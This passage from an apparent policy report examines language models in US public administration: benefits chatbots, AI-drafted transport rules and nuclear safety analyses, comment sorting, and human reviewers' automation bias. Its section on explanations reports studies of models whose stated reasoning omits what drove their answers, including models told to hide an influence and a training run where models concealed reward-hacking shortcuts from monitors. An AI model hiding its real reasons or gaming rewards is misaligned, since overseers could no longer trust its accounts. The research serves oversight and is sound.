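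Coded rules can also be inspected only by people with access to the code, and no US government agency published its eligibility code as open source when Digital Government Hub did its research. Existing systems already make serious mistakes, though the reporting doesn't mention language models being used to build them. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan who was eligible for Medicaid but lost out in 2025 because of an error in the state's system. She had to find the fault from outside the system, so it was of little use to her that experts could have checked the rule. She needed months to get the decision reversed and wanted to give up several times.

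The two designs suit different parts of a claim, so an agency could sensibly use both. Earnings thresholds can be written as code. Whether a worker had good reason to quit depends on facts that no programmer can list in advance, so a person has to ask about them, perhaps with a model's help.

### What testing costs and reveals

Useful tests can take little work. Ho and colleagues searched state websites for chatbots that advise unemployed people, found them in 25 states and asked each three questions. Fourteen gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to bring, and six on whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. Georgia had advertised 99% accuracy for its chatbot, which could not answer the question about documents. New York's chatbot, which had won an award, answered none of the three questions.

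Most of these chatbots relied on prepared answers. Five appeared to use generative AI, and they did much better on the three questions, so the researchers gave them eleven harder ones. Mississippi's and Indiana's each got ten right, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three. All five avoided the trap in a question that wrongly asserted that simply being unhappy at work is a good enough reason to quit. Most of their errors involved sums and dates. Michigan's chatbot correctly explained that the base period is the first four of the last five completed quarters and listed the right five, but then picked the last four.

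Eleven questions are too few to rank the states, but they revealed faults that a satisfaction survey would miss, because people can be satisfied with a confident wrong answer. Indiana's chatbot contradicted the state's handbook on several questions in August 2024, but made only one mistake when the test was repeated in July 2025.

Testing staff at work takes more staff time. Colorado had to take adjudicators away from live claims during a backlog and have quality reviewers make 1,598 comparisons. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and did not finish. This demand on staff may explain why few agencies run such trials, but without them officials have to rely on what they and their suppliers believe. A Wisconsin official said that a statistical model which cleared the state's unemployment backlog "made no mistakes". State auditors reported projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8%,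 and found that the agency had tested the model's accuracy only before using it.

A government can keep testing for decades, as the US has with its tax agency, the IRS. The IRS began answering taxpayers' questions by telephone in 1974, and Congress's audit office, the GAO, then tested the line with questions whose answers it knew. A small early study found about 87% of answers correct. In 1987, after the GAO had improved its questions and sampling, it found 38% wrong or incomplete. The IRS objected to the GAO's methods and built its own system of test calls in 1988, which the GAO checked and found reliable. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9%, and in 2023 the IRS reported 90.4% accuracy.

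As the IRS's answers improved, waiting times grew, and by 2009 the agency was planning for nearly three in ten callers not to get through at all. Accuracy figures alone would not have shown this. State unemployment lines get even less scrutiny. Independent researchers had to make 2,000 calls in 2021 to find that fewer than 40% reached a person.

The IRS also tried software that, like Colorado's assistant, guided staff through the questions to ask a taxpayer. In a 1989 pilot, accuracy appeared to improve by 21%. The GAO then found that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further money until the IRS had tested it again. Ho and colleagues argue that the law already requires agencies to evaluate AI in this way before it affects people's benefits.

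## Language models drafting safety rules and licensing documents for infrastructure

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal safety rules with Gemini, Google's language model. The report drew on department records and interviews with six employees. A mistake in a safety rule applies to every pipeline, aircraft or freight train that the rule covers, whereas a poor question in Colorado could leave one claimant without a benefit, and that person could appeal.

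### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

To make a rule, a federal agency normally publishes a proposal with two main parts. The regulatory text sets out what companies must do, and the preamble explains why. Anyone may comment, and the agency has to answer the significant objections when it issues the final rule. Drafting alone can take months or years.

More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. One recalled the presenter claiming that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. Another recalled him calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad". He asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposal but appeared to lack the regulatory text, the only part that companies would have to obey.

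In January the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to the meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and that the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

Rule writers objected that the work requires knowledge of the subject, the existing regulations and the case law, and that an oversight could injure or kill people. The presenter expected staff to catch any hallucinations, and one employee took this to mean that their job would be to proofread. By then the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, who left before the plan existed, compared it to giving the work to "a high school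 intern". Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

The plan has produced little that outsiders can examine. One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January. No rule the department has published since appears to have been publicly identified as drafted by a model. In 2026 it proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automated driving, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*, but that policy choice is not evidence of AI drafting. In its *Compliance Plan* for AI, the Department of Transportation admits that it lacks some of the technical capabilities it needs to use the technology at scale.

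The Treasury, too, has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

### Who uses models in nuclear licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States, while the Department of Energy authorises experimental ones at its own sites. Both require a safety analysis, which describes the plant, examines possible accidents and sets limits on how the plant may run. Companies and national laboratories are testing language models for writing these analyses, and NRC staff are using language models to help review applications.

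The developers argue mainly that these tools save time and money. The NRC charged applicants $318 an hour for its reviewers' work in the 2025 fiscal year and a lower rate of $148 for advanced reactors from October 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *INL to use Microsoft’s AI to streamline nuclear licensing* (2025). In March the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, had taken a day to write a 208-page licensing document that would typically take a team of people four to six weeks.

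The document was chapter 5 of an application for a generic gas-cooled reactor, and Gordian worked from safety analyses written by experts. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert reviewer found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The department also credits the tool with finding gaps in its source material, which could spare reviewers a round of questions. But Gordian did not reliably distinguish safety limits from operating ranges. Operators normally keep a temperature within its operating range and must never let it pass the safety limit. A document that gave one in place of the other could lead operators to treat a dangerous temperature as normal. The department has announced plans for a scoring system but has not published an error rate.

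The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is testing an internal generative AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant, and its staff use Microsoft's Copilot to help with licensing reviews. Basia Sall, the agency's deputy chief AI officer, credited AI with shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The agency was also cutting its time estimates by at least 15% and drafting its evaluations earlier, so AI may be only partly responsible for the shorter reviews.

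*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a developer's presentation, puts the savings higher, at 65% in time and up to 77% in labour. It also suggests that applying the same method to all US regulatory paperwork could save almost 1% of the country's GDP. This extrapolation assumes that the method would work as well on other agencies' paperwork as on nuclear reviews.

### What the laboratory tests found

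Much of the best evidence for caution comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre that is developing these tools. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a Microsoft tool built on GPT-4o write the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical small reactor. The tool searched the project's engineering documents and passed relevant extracts to the model, much as Nevada's appeals tool does with the law.

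The containment building is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The design documents allowed it to leak up to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second in a pressure test, but the model wrote 10,500, a figure that appeared in none of its sources. It also described an emergency cooling system and boric acid controls, which belong to other types of reactor. One reviewer objected to a stated heat output of 600 megawatts, because the test facility can host reactors of only up to 20 megawatts.

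The team gave the task for one section to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both got the leak limit right, and Claude received full marks on all four measures of quality, but GPT-5.2 left out the reactor's emergency shutdown system. This test covered only one section, but the results suggest that much of the trouble came from using an older model, GPT-4o. The laboratory had used it because its government cloud service had not yet approved anything newer, so agencies may get accuracy improvements later than other users.

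Nuclear safety analysts estimated that starting from the draft would halve the time needed to produce the document. Sinha Roy and colleagues call this a "demonstrated" reduction, but nobody timed an analyst correcting the draft or writing the chapter from scratch. The test also had no human-written chapter in the same format for comparison, so it could not show whether people would have made fewer mistakes.

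In an earlier study at the laboratory, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) asked models to recreate parts of an application to increase the power of the Farley nuclear plant in Alabama. One draft stated that updated loads on the control rod machinery were within the allowed limits, although nobody had calculated them. It also gave a coolant temperature of 554.2°F instead of 541.1°F. When the researchers supplied extracts from Farley's documents, the model wrote 553.8°F and cited the wrong edition of the engineering code.

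The same study tested models on 450 questions about the Farley application, with another model grading the answers from 0 to 100. The laboratory's main model, based on GPT-4o, averaged 58.7 when it was given no extracts. Its score fell to 52.7 with extracts found by simple word matching, and to 46.3 with extracts found by a search model that the company Atomic Canyon designed for nuclear documents. Stronger models reached 100% on some questions, but slight changes in wording could make them answer wrongly. All these models are now old, but the results still weaken the common assurance that supplying the right documents will keep a model accurate. The search can miss the relevant page, and the model can fail to use the page it receives.

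### Following an error through the safeguards

No accident appears to have been publicly traced to a rule or nuclear document that a language model drafted. This offers little reassurance because the nuclear drafts described here were only tests. The Everstar document and the laboratory's 2026 chapter were about a hypothetical reactor, and the Farley drafts recreated parts of an application that the NRC had already approved. The documented failures are errors in drafts, so the risk depends on whether later checks would catch such errors.

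If the leak limit of 10,500 had gone into a real application, a building that leaked 8,000 cubic centimetres a second would have passed a test it should fail. Any expert who compared the figure with the design document would spot the mistake, as the Idaho team did. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff review every application, and an independent committee of experts also advises on important ones. For a planned plant in Texas, the committee examined the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics" in the safety case, according to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026). A miscopied number would not be among those topics, so catching it would fall mainly to the staff. They are also working faster, because a presidential order gives the agency 18 months to decide on new reactors, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025).

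A program that compares documents might flag the conflict between 5,500 and 10,500 in seconds, provided that someone gives it a document with the correct figure. If the applicant's model had written 10,500 in every chapter, comparing the chapters would reveal no conflict. The calculation that nobody performed at Farley is harder to catch because the draft contains no wrong number to compare, so a reviewer would have to ask to see the calculation.

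In a hypothetical example, engineers want a transport safety rule to require pipeline companies to shut off the gas within 30 minutes of the first sign of a rupture. A language model drafts the rule but gives companies 30 minutes from when they *confirm* a rupture, and the proofreader misses the change. A company that takes two hours to confirm a rupture could then let gas escape for two and a half hours without breaking the rule.

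The department publishes the proposal and invites comments. Pipeline companies are the most likely to notice the wording, since they know how long confirmation takes, but the mistake saves them money, so they have little reason to mention it. If the model had made the rule too strict, they would probably object at once. Public comment is therefore more likely to expose errors that burden industry than errors that endanger the public, which safety groups, unions or residents would have to find. Zerzan also told the January meeting, "We're flooding the zone." Proposing many rules at once leaves those groups less time to review each one.

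A court could strike the rule down, but only if someone with a right to sue noticed the problem and brought a case. Judges mainly ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave coherent reasons, and they usually defer to it on technical questions. If the agency promised action at the first sign of a rupture in the preamble, the contradiction might decide the case. But the preamble may instead contain a persuasive justification for the wrong wording if the model wrote that too.

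Former officials warn that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Agencies often buy models under rules for ordinary commercial products. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, argues that these rules are badly suited to making suppliers disclose training data or audit logs. Without those records, agencies could struggle to defend their actions.

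### Comments read by machine

Suppose a retired pipeline engineer does notice the word "confirm" and writes to the department. The comment is useful only if an official learns what the engineer wrote. Proposals can attract thousands of comments, and agencies have begun to sort them with language models. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is one such agency, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

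*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, May 2026) tested how far the result depends on the choice of model. It used 1,260 comments on a proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP, the food aid programme. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium each recorded whether a comment supported the proposal and what its main argument was.

In the first test, the models described the argument in a word or two of their own, and the researchers ran five versions of the prompt. In the second, the models chose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had written for the same comments, and each model did this ten times. The researchers grouped labels with similar meanings, took each model's most frequent answer for each comment, and compared these answers across the four models.

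| Result for each comment | Models' own labels | Experts' categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four models agreed | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement over support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The models matched a human reading of 150 comments 91% to 96% of the time when identifying support or opposition. When assigning themes from the experts' categories, they matched the human choice only 41% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. An agency that tested only for support and opposition could wrongly conclude that its software handled comments well.

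Some of the disagreement is reasonable. A convenience store worker wrote that the proposal would force shops to display perishable food that would spoil. Gemini labelled the comment "Inventory waste", while GPT-5.4 chose "small store burden". Both labels fit, but an official who saw only the second might never learn that anyone had raised spoiled food as a concern. The first test probably exaggerates the differences, because the grouping software had to decide which short labels meant the same thing. The study also covered only one proposal and did not measure how often human readers would disagree, so it cannot show that people would sort the comments more consistently.

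The models' main strength is of limited use to an agency, because one sound technical objection to a rule can matter more than a thousand expressions of support. A model might correctly record that the pipeline engineer opposes the rule but file the comment under "deadlines" with 400 complaints that 30 minutes is too short. An official who reads the summary would then miss the engineer's point about the word "confirm".

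Najera and colleagues recommend running several models and having a person read the comments on which the models disagree. In their second test, that would have left 883 of the 1,260 comments for people to read, so the agency would have saved less than a third of the reading. The agency could still miss the engineer's point, because all four models might agree on "deadlines".

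## Why a model's stated reasons may not explain its output

Suppose a language model recommends refusing benefits to Ruth Calder, the laundry worker with the damaged spine, and then drafts her letter. The key evidence is the physiotherapist's note that she can stand for twenty minutes at a time. The note leaves open how long she could stand over a whole day, so the model could write a respectable letter for either outcome:

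| Outcome | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|
| Refused | You can stand for twenty minutes at a time. With short rests, you could stand for most of a working day. You can therefore do lighter work than your old job. |
| Granted | You cannot stand for more than twenty minutes at a time, so you could not stand for most of a working day. Given your age, education and experience, you could not adjust to other work. |

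Both versions rely on a true fact and address the right legal question, and a busy official might sign either. A fluent letter is therefore poor evidence of why the model recommended what it did.

### Three things called an explanation

Suppose also that the model would have recommended paying Calder if she had completed her form in more polished English. The word "explanation" could then refer to three things. The cause of the output, inside the model, was her English. The reasons the model gave were about standing. The legal ground, which the agency would have to defend on appeal, was that she could do lighter work.

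The legal ground might be sound even though the cause was improper, because Calder might be able to do lighter work. If she appealed, a judge could check that ground against the medical evidence and correct the decision without learning that her English had affected it. Nobody would then look for other claimants whose English had counted against them.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 invented loan applications. Three had approval rates 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points higher when the wording suggested the applicant was proficient in English. In most of the decisions that changed, these models did not give English proficiency as a reason.

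### How researchers test for a faithful explanation

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this reasoning as faithful if the information that determines the answer passes through it. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer. It must also contain everything in the prompt that affected the answer, so the reasoning in Calder's case fails this condition if it omits her English. Finally, changing the reasoning must change the answer. If it doesn't, the model may be answering directly from the file without using the reasoning.

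Researchers usually test this by changing the input. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following procedure on 12 models that anyone can download:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
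4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches to the professor's answer but its reasoning discusses only chemistry, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer.

A test closer to administrative work changes one attribute of an application, as Rickman did with gender in care records. In one pair from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the applications differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. The stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, while the stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither answer cited religion as a factor. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses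 where the decision had changed.

Researchers can also delete the reasoning and see whether the answer stays the same. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), deleting it changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that most answers did not depend on the reasoning. The tasks included spotting anachronisms, which models can often do without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning probably matters more when a problem takes several steps.

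### What the tests have found

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. By Young's account, the cues systematically changed models' answers, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave hints to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

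Young's results from 2026 are better but vary widely, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models did not do consistently better. The kind of hint also mattered:

| Hint | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
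| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Case files are full of earlier decisions and experts' opinions, which resemble the two hints that models acknowledged least often. A doctor's opinion is proper evidence, but an official who reads a recommendation to refuse Calder needs to know whether it is based mainly on an earlier refusal.

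These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, probably in part because the hints were more obvious and the test for acknowledging them was looser. Classifying the same responses differently raised the average for all 12 models from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Young also searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. A text can mention a hint without disclosing that the model relied on it, but a claimant who receives only the final letter may still get less information than the reasoning contains.

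Models can give unfaithful reasons even when nobody plants a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models pairs of opposite questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that a river in India lay south of a salt flat in Argentina, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lay south of the river, it usually answered no again, arguing that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents. Models contradicted themselves in this way on 0.04% to 13% of question pairs, depending on the model.

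Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result, 0.04%, but it had failed to acknowledge three-quarters of the hints in Anthropic's test. The two rates measure different things, since the hint test includes only cases in which a hint changed the answer. Even so, an agency could not infer from a model's consistency on simple questions that its stated reasons on a disputed claim would be complete.

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) compared accidental influence with deliberate concealment. They tested seven models on tasks that included rating job candidates and judging medical urgency. Some prompts contained an irrelevant detail, such as a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde. In others, they instructed the model to act on the detail and hide that it had. Another AI model then checked the reasoning for the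 detail's influence.

This checker caught 60% to 94% of the cases in which the model had instructions to hide the influence, because the instructions tended to show up in the reasoning. When the detail was only a passing remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task. In everyday choices, such as which flight to book, the checker caught only 16%, although it was given the exact detail to look for. When the model had to piece the detail together from scattered facts, detection rose from 12% to 51%. The reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to work out the detail, but the checker still missed about half of these cases.

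None of these tests covered the strongest models of late 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish on how well people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than Google's earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. A newer model may therefore make fewer mistakes on Calder's file and still give a less useful account of how it reached its answer.

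### When the wording improves and the behaviour does not

An agency that finds an improper consideration in a model's reasoning might ask the supplier to train it out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that shows the danger of doing so. The run included a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises a test and prints the expected answer. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

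Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

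If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it did not mention had risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who checked the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have seen what looked like a great improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The size of the effect could differ in other models. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

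Instructions in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Duzan and Cooper Stickland added the kind of guidance a developer might use to stop irrelevant details from influencing a model. In everyday choices, the checker's detection rate fell from 16% to 5%, but the details still influenced the answers. If a benefits agency told its model to disregard claimants' English, the stated reasons might no longer mention it even though it still affected the recommendations. The agency would have to vary the English and compare the results to find out.

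### The case against generated justifications

*Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) describes a hypothetical system in which one program decides disability claims and another explains the decisions. The first would score each claim by the words in it. An ability to walk might count 50 points against a claimant, but only 25 if the record adds that she uses a walker and can manage only 300 feet. Machine learning could add so many exceptions to such rules that nobody could give a readable account of a score. The agency might then ask a language model to write a refusal in the style of past decisions.

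Pasquale and Malgieri argue that an agency should not use a language model to write the letter explaining a person's score. Fair procedure requires the agency to identify the actual grounds for its action, and they think a system that predicts the next word cannot do this reliably. It may also invent facts or repeat biases. Their deeper objection, which would remain even if developers fixed those faults, is that the model would write reasons to fit a result that something else had produced, and the polished letter would hide the real basis of the score.

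Pasquale and Malgieri would allow scoring only to approve the most urgent claims quickly, without written reasons. In one group of about 1.04 million American applicants, 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for benefits they were owed. Pasquale and Malgieri would never let automation refuse a claim that was at all plausible, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without an income, while a wrong approval costs the public a little money.

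Human officials rationalise too. A judge may decide on instinct and look for reasons afterwards. When a US disability claimant lost because the case went to an unusually severe judge, the refusal letter would not have given that as a reason. Appeals mostly test whether the stated reasons are sound, regardless of how the official reached the decision. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed that courts could use machine-written opinions if readers could not distinguish them from those written by expert judges.

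This reply is right that human reasons are no gold standard. None of the studies described here gave officials the tests that the models took, so they don't show whether officials' reasons are more faithful than the models'. Pasquale and Malgieri's doubts about what language models can do are also dated, since newer models apply clear rules much more reliably than those of 2024.

But writing reasons can change a human decision. As Pasquale and Malgieri point out, a judge who starts with a snap judgment may return to the statute to write the opinion, find that the statute does not support the result, and decide differently. The agency loses that check when it uses a model, because a model told to justify a score will usually produce a competent letter whatever the score. Volokh's test would not restore the check, because both of Calder's letters could pass.

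The objection is strongest when a decision is based on a score and a language model writes the explanation, because the model may have no information about what determined the score. It is much weaker when an official has read the file, settled on the reasons and asks a model only to word them clearly. The more common design falls between these two, with a model both recommending an outcome and drafting the reasons. An official who approves such a draft should be able to defend its reasons from the file alone.

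### What can help

The problem doesn't arise when ordinary code refuses a claim because earnings exceed the limit. That comparison is the cause of the refusal, the stated reason and the legal ground. Calder's ability to work can't be reduced to such a comparison, so an agency that uses a language model to assess it needs other ways to address the problem.

The letter can quote a passage from the file for each claim and give its page number. Simple software can check that the quotation appears in the file, and Calder can check whether it supports the claim. These checks would expose many hallucinations, but they cannot show that the passage caused the output, since both of her letters could quote the same note. They also cannot reveal a passage that the model left out.

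**Rerunning a case with altered facts** is the most direct test of cause, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Suppose an agency runs Calder's file 20 times as written and gets 17 refusals, then corrects only her English and gets four in another 20 runs. Her English almost certainly affected the result. A single changed answer would prove little, because the output can vary by chance.

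Small effects show up only across many files. The 3.7-point difference for religion came from 2,500 loan applications, and this average cannot identify which applicants lost out. The method also tests only what someone thinks to change. When Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues planted secret biases in a model, their automated version of the method detected 85% of them. Edits can also change more than intended, and after a quality check the researchers discarded 42% of the attributes they had planned to test. Even a clear result shows only that a fact affected the output, not whether the law allows it to.

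**Interpretability tools** examine the numbers inside a model as it runs. The study of opposite questions used them and found signs of a leaning towards yes or no before the model had written any reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites similar work on models that settle on an answer early but go on producing reasoning. The tools can give evidence that the stated reasoning came too late to cause the answer. But using them requires access to a model's internals, which an agency that rents a commercial model usually lacks. A finding that the answer was detectable early would also not give Calder a ground she could contest.

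Rerunning a case depends on an audit trail, though the trail does not explain the decision by itself. The trail should include the model's reasoning as well as the letter, because hints often appeared in only one of the two.

Suppliers may not hand over the model's full reasoning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland could obtain only summaries of it for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, and an agency using the same service would also have had only summaries in its records. Developers have some good reasons to withhold the full text, because competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified outsiders access so they can check developers' claims. An agency could make similar access a condition of its contract, but even the full reasoning might not mention Calder's English.

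## What human reviewers catch and miss

In most of these cases, officials and companies have answered criticism by saying that a person checks the software's output. That person has to compare the output with the evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not reveal what caused its output. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how well professionals do this by giving them advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Good advice usually improved their decisions, and bad advice made them worse.

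### Trusting too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it came from a machine. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

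Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes. An examiner who suspects that people exaggerate back pain might accept a summary that makes Ruth Calder look fit for work, but search the file for mistakes if it makes her look disabled. The examiner would catch some errors, but mostly those in claimants' favour.

In three Dutch experiments published in 2022, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias and for a tendency to follow advice that matches stereotypes. They found no automation bias, meaning that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants in another experiment were not, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory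 algorithm in childcare benefits had made officials more alert. The experiments did not involve language models. Participants may also have trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much, which comparing the two would not reveal.

Professionals may resist bad advice better than the volunteers in many laboratory studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

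### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to benefits work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities that help people apply for SNAP, the US food aid programme. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. The researchers gave 94 of them a chatbot suggestion with every question, and set in advance how many suggestions would be wrong.

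Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the answers right. Those whose chatbot was 53% to 73% accurate scored 57%, and those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored 76%. Even the poor chatbots therefore helped on average. But anyone who had copied the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%, so the caseworkers rejected many correct answers.

For 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion at least some of the time, the researchers compared the effects of right and wrong suggestions:

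| Difficulty | Accuracy with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on questions that caseworkers could usually answer alone. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are correct, caseworkers' expected accuracy on easy questions, in per cent, is:

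85*p* + 30(1 − *p*)

On easy questions, where people scored 75% unaided, the chatbot would help only if it were right more than about 81% of the time. On hard questions, it would help even if it were right only about 17% of the time. The threshold for easy questions is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Still, an agency could reasonably offer a chatbot for unusual problems and leave routine ones to its staff.

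The caseworkers gave estimates of a chatbot's accuracy that had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they did not follow accurate chatbots significantly more often than inaccurate ones. The suggestions barely changed the median time per question, which was 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

### Doctors trained to use AI

Training does not prevent these mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

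Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered advice in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice was sound for everyone, the second group averaged only about 62% on the other three. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

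Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The larger fall among inexperienced reviewers is a concern for agencies with high staff turnover, such as the Home Office.

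The strongest evidence for working with a model comes from the same kind of trial. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models took a similar test. Those with a model scored 71.4%, while those with only ordinary medical references scored 42.6%. An earlier trial, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found almost no benefit, with scores of 76% with a model and 74% without. Training may explain some of the difference, but the doctors in the earlier trial also did much better without a model, so they had less room to improve.

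In both trials, the model alone scored higher than the doctors who used it. Averages like these support using models, but they are of little use in judging how well reviewers do their main job, which is to catch the model's errors.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

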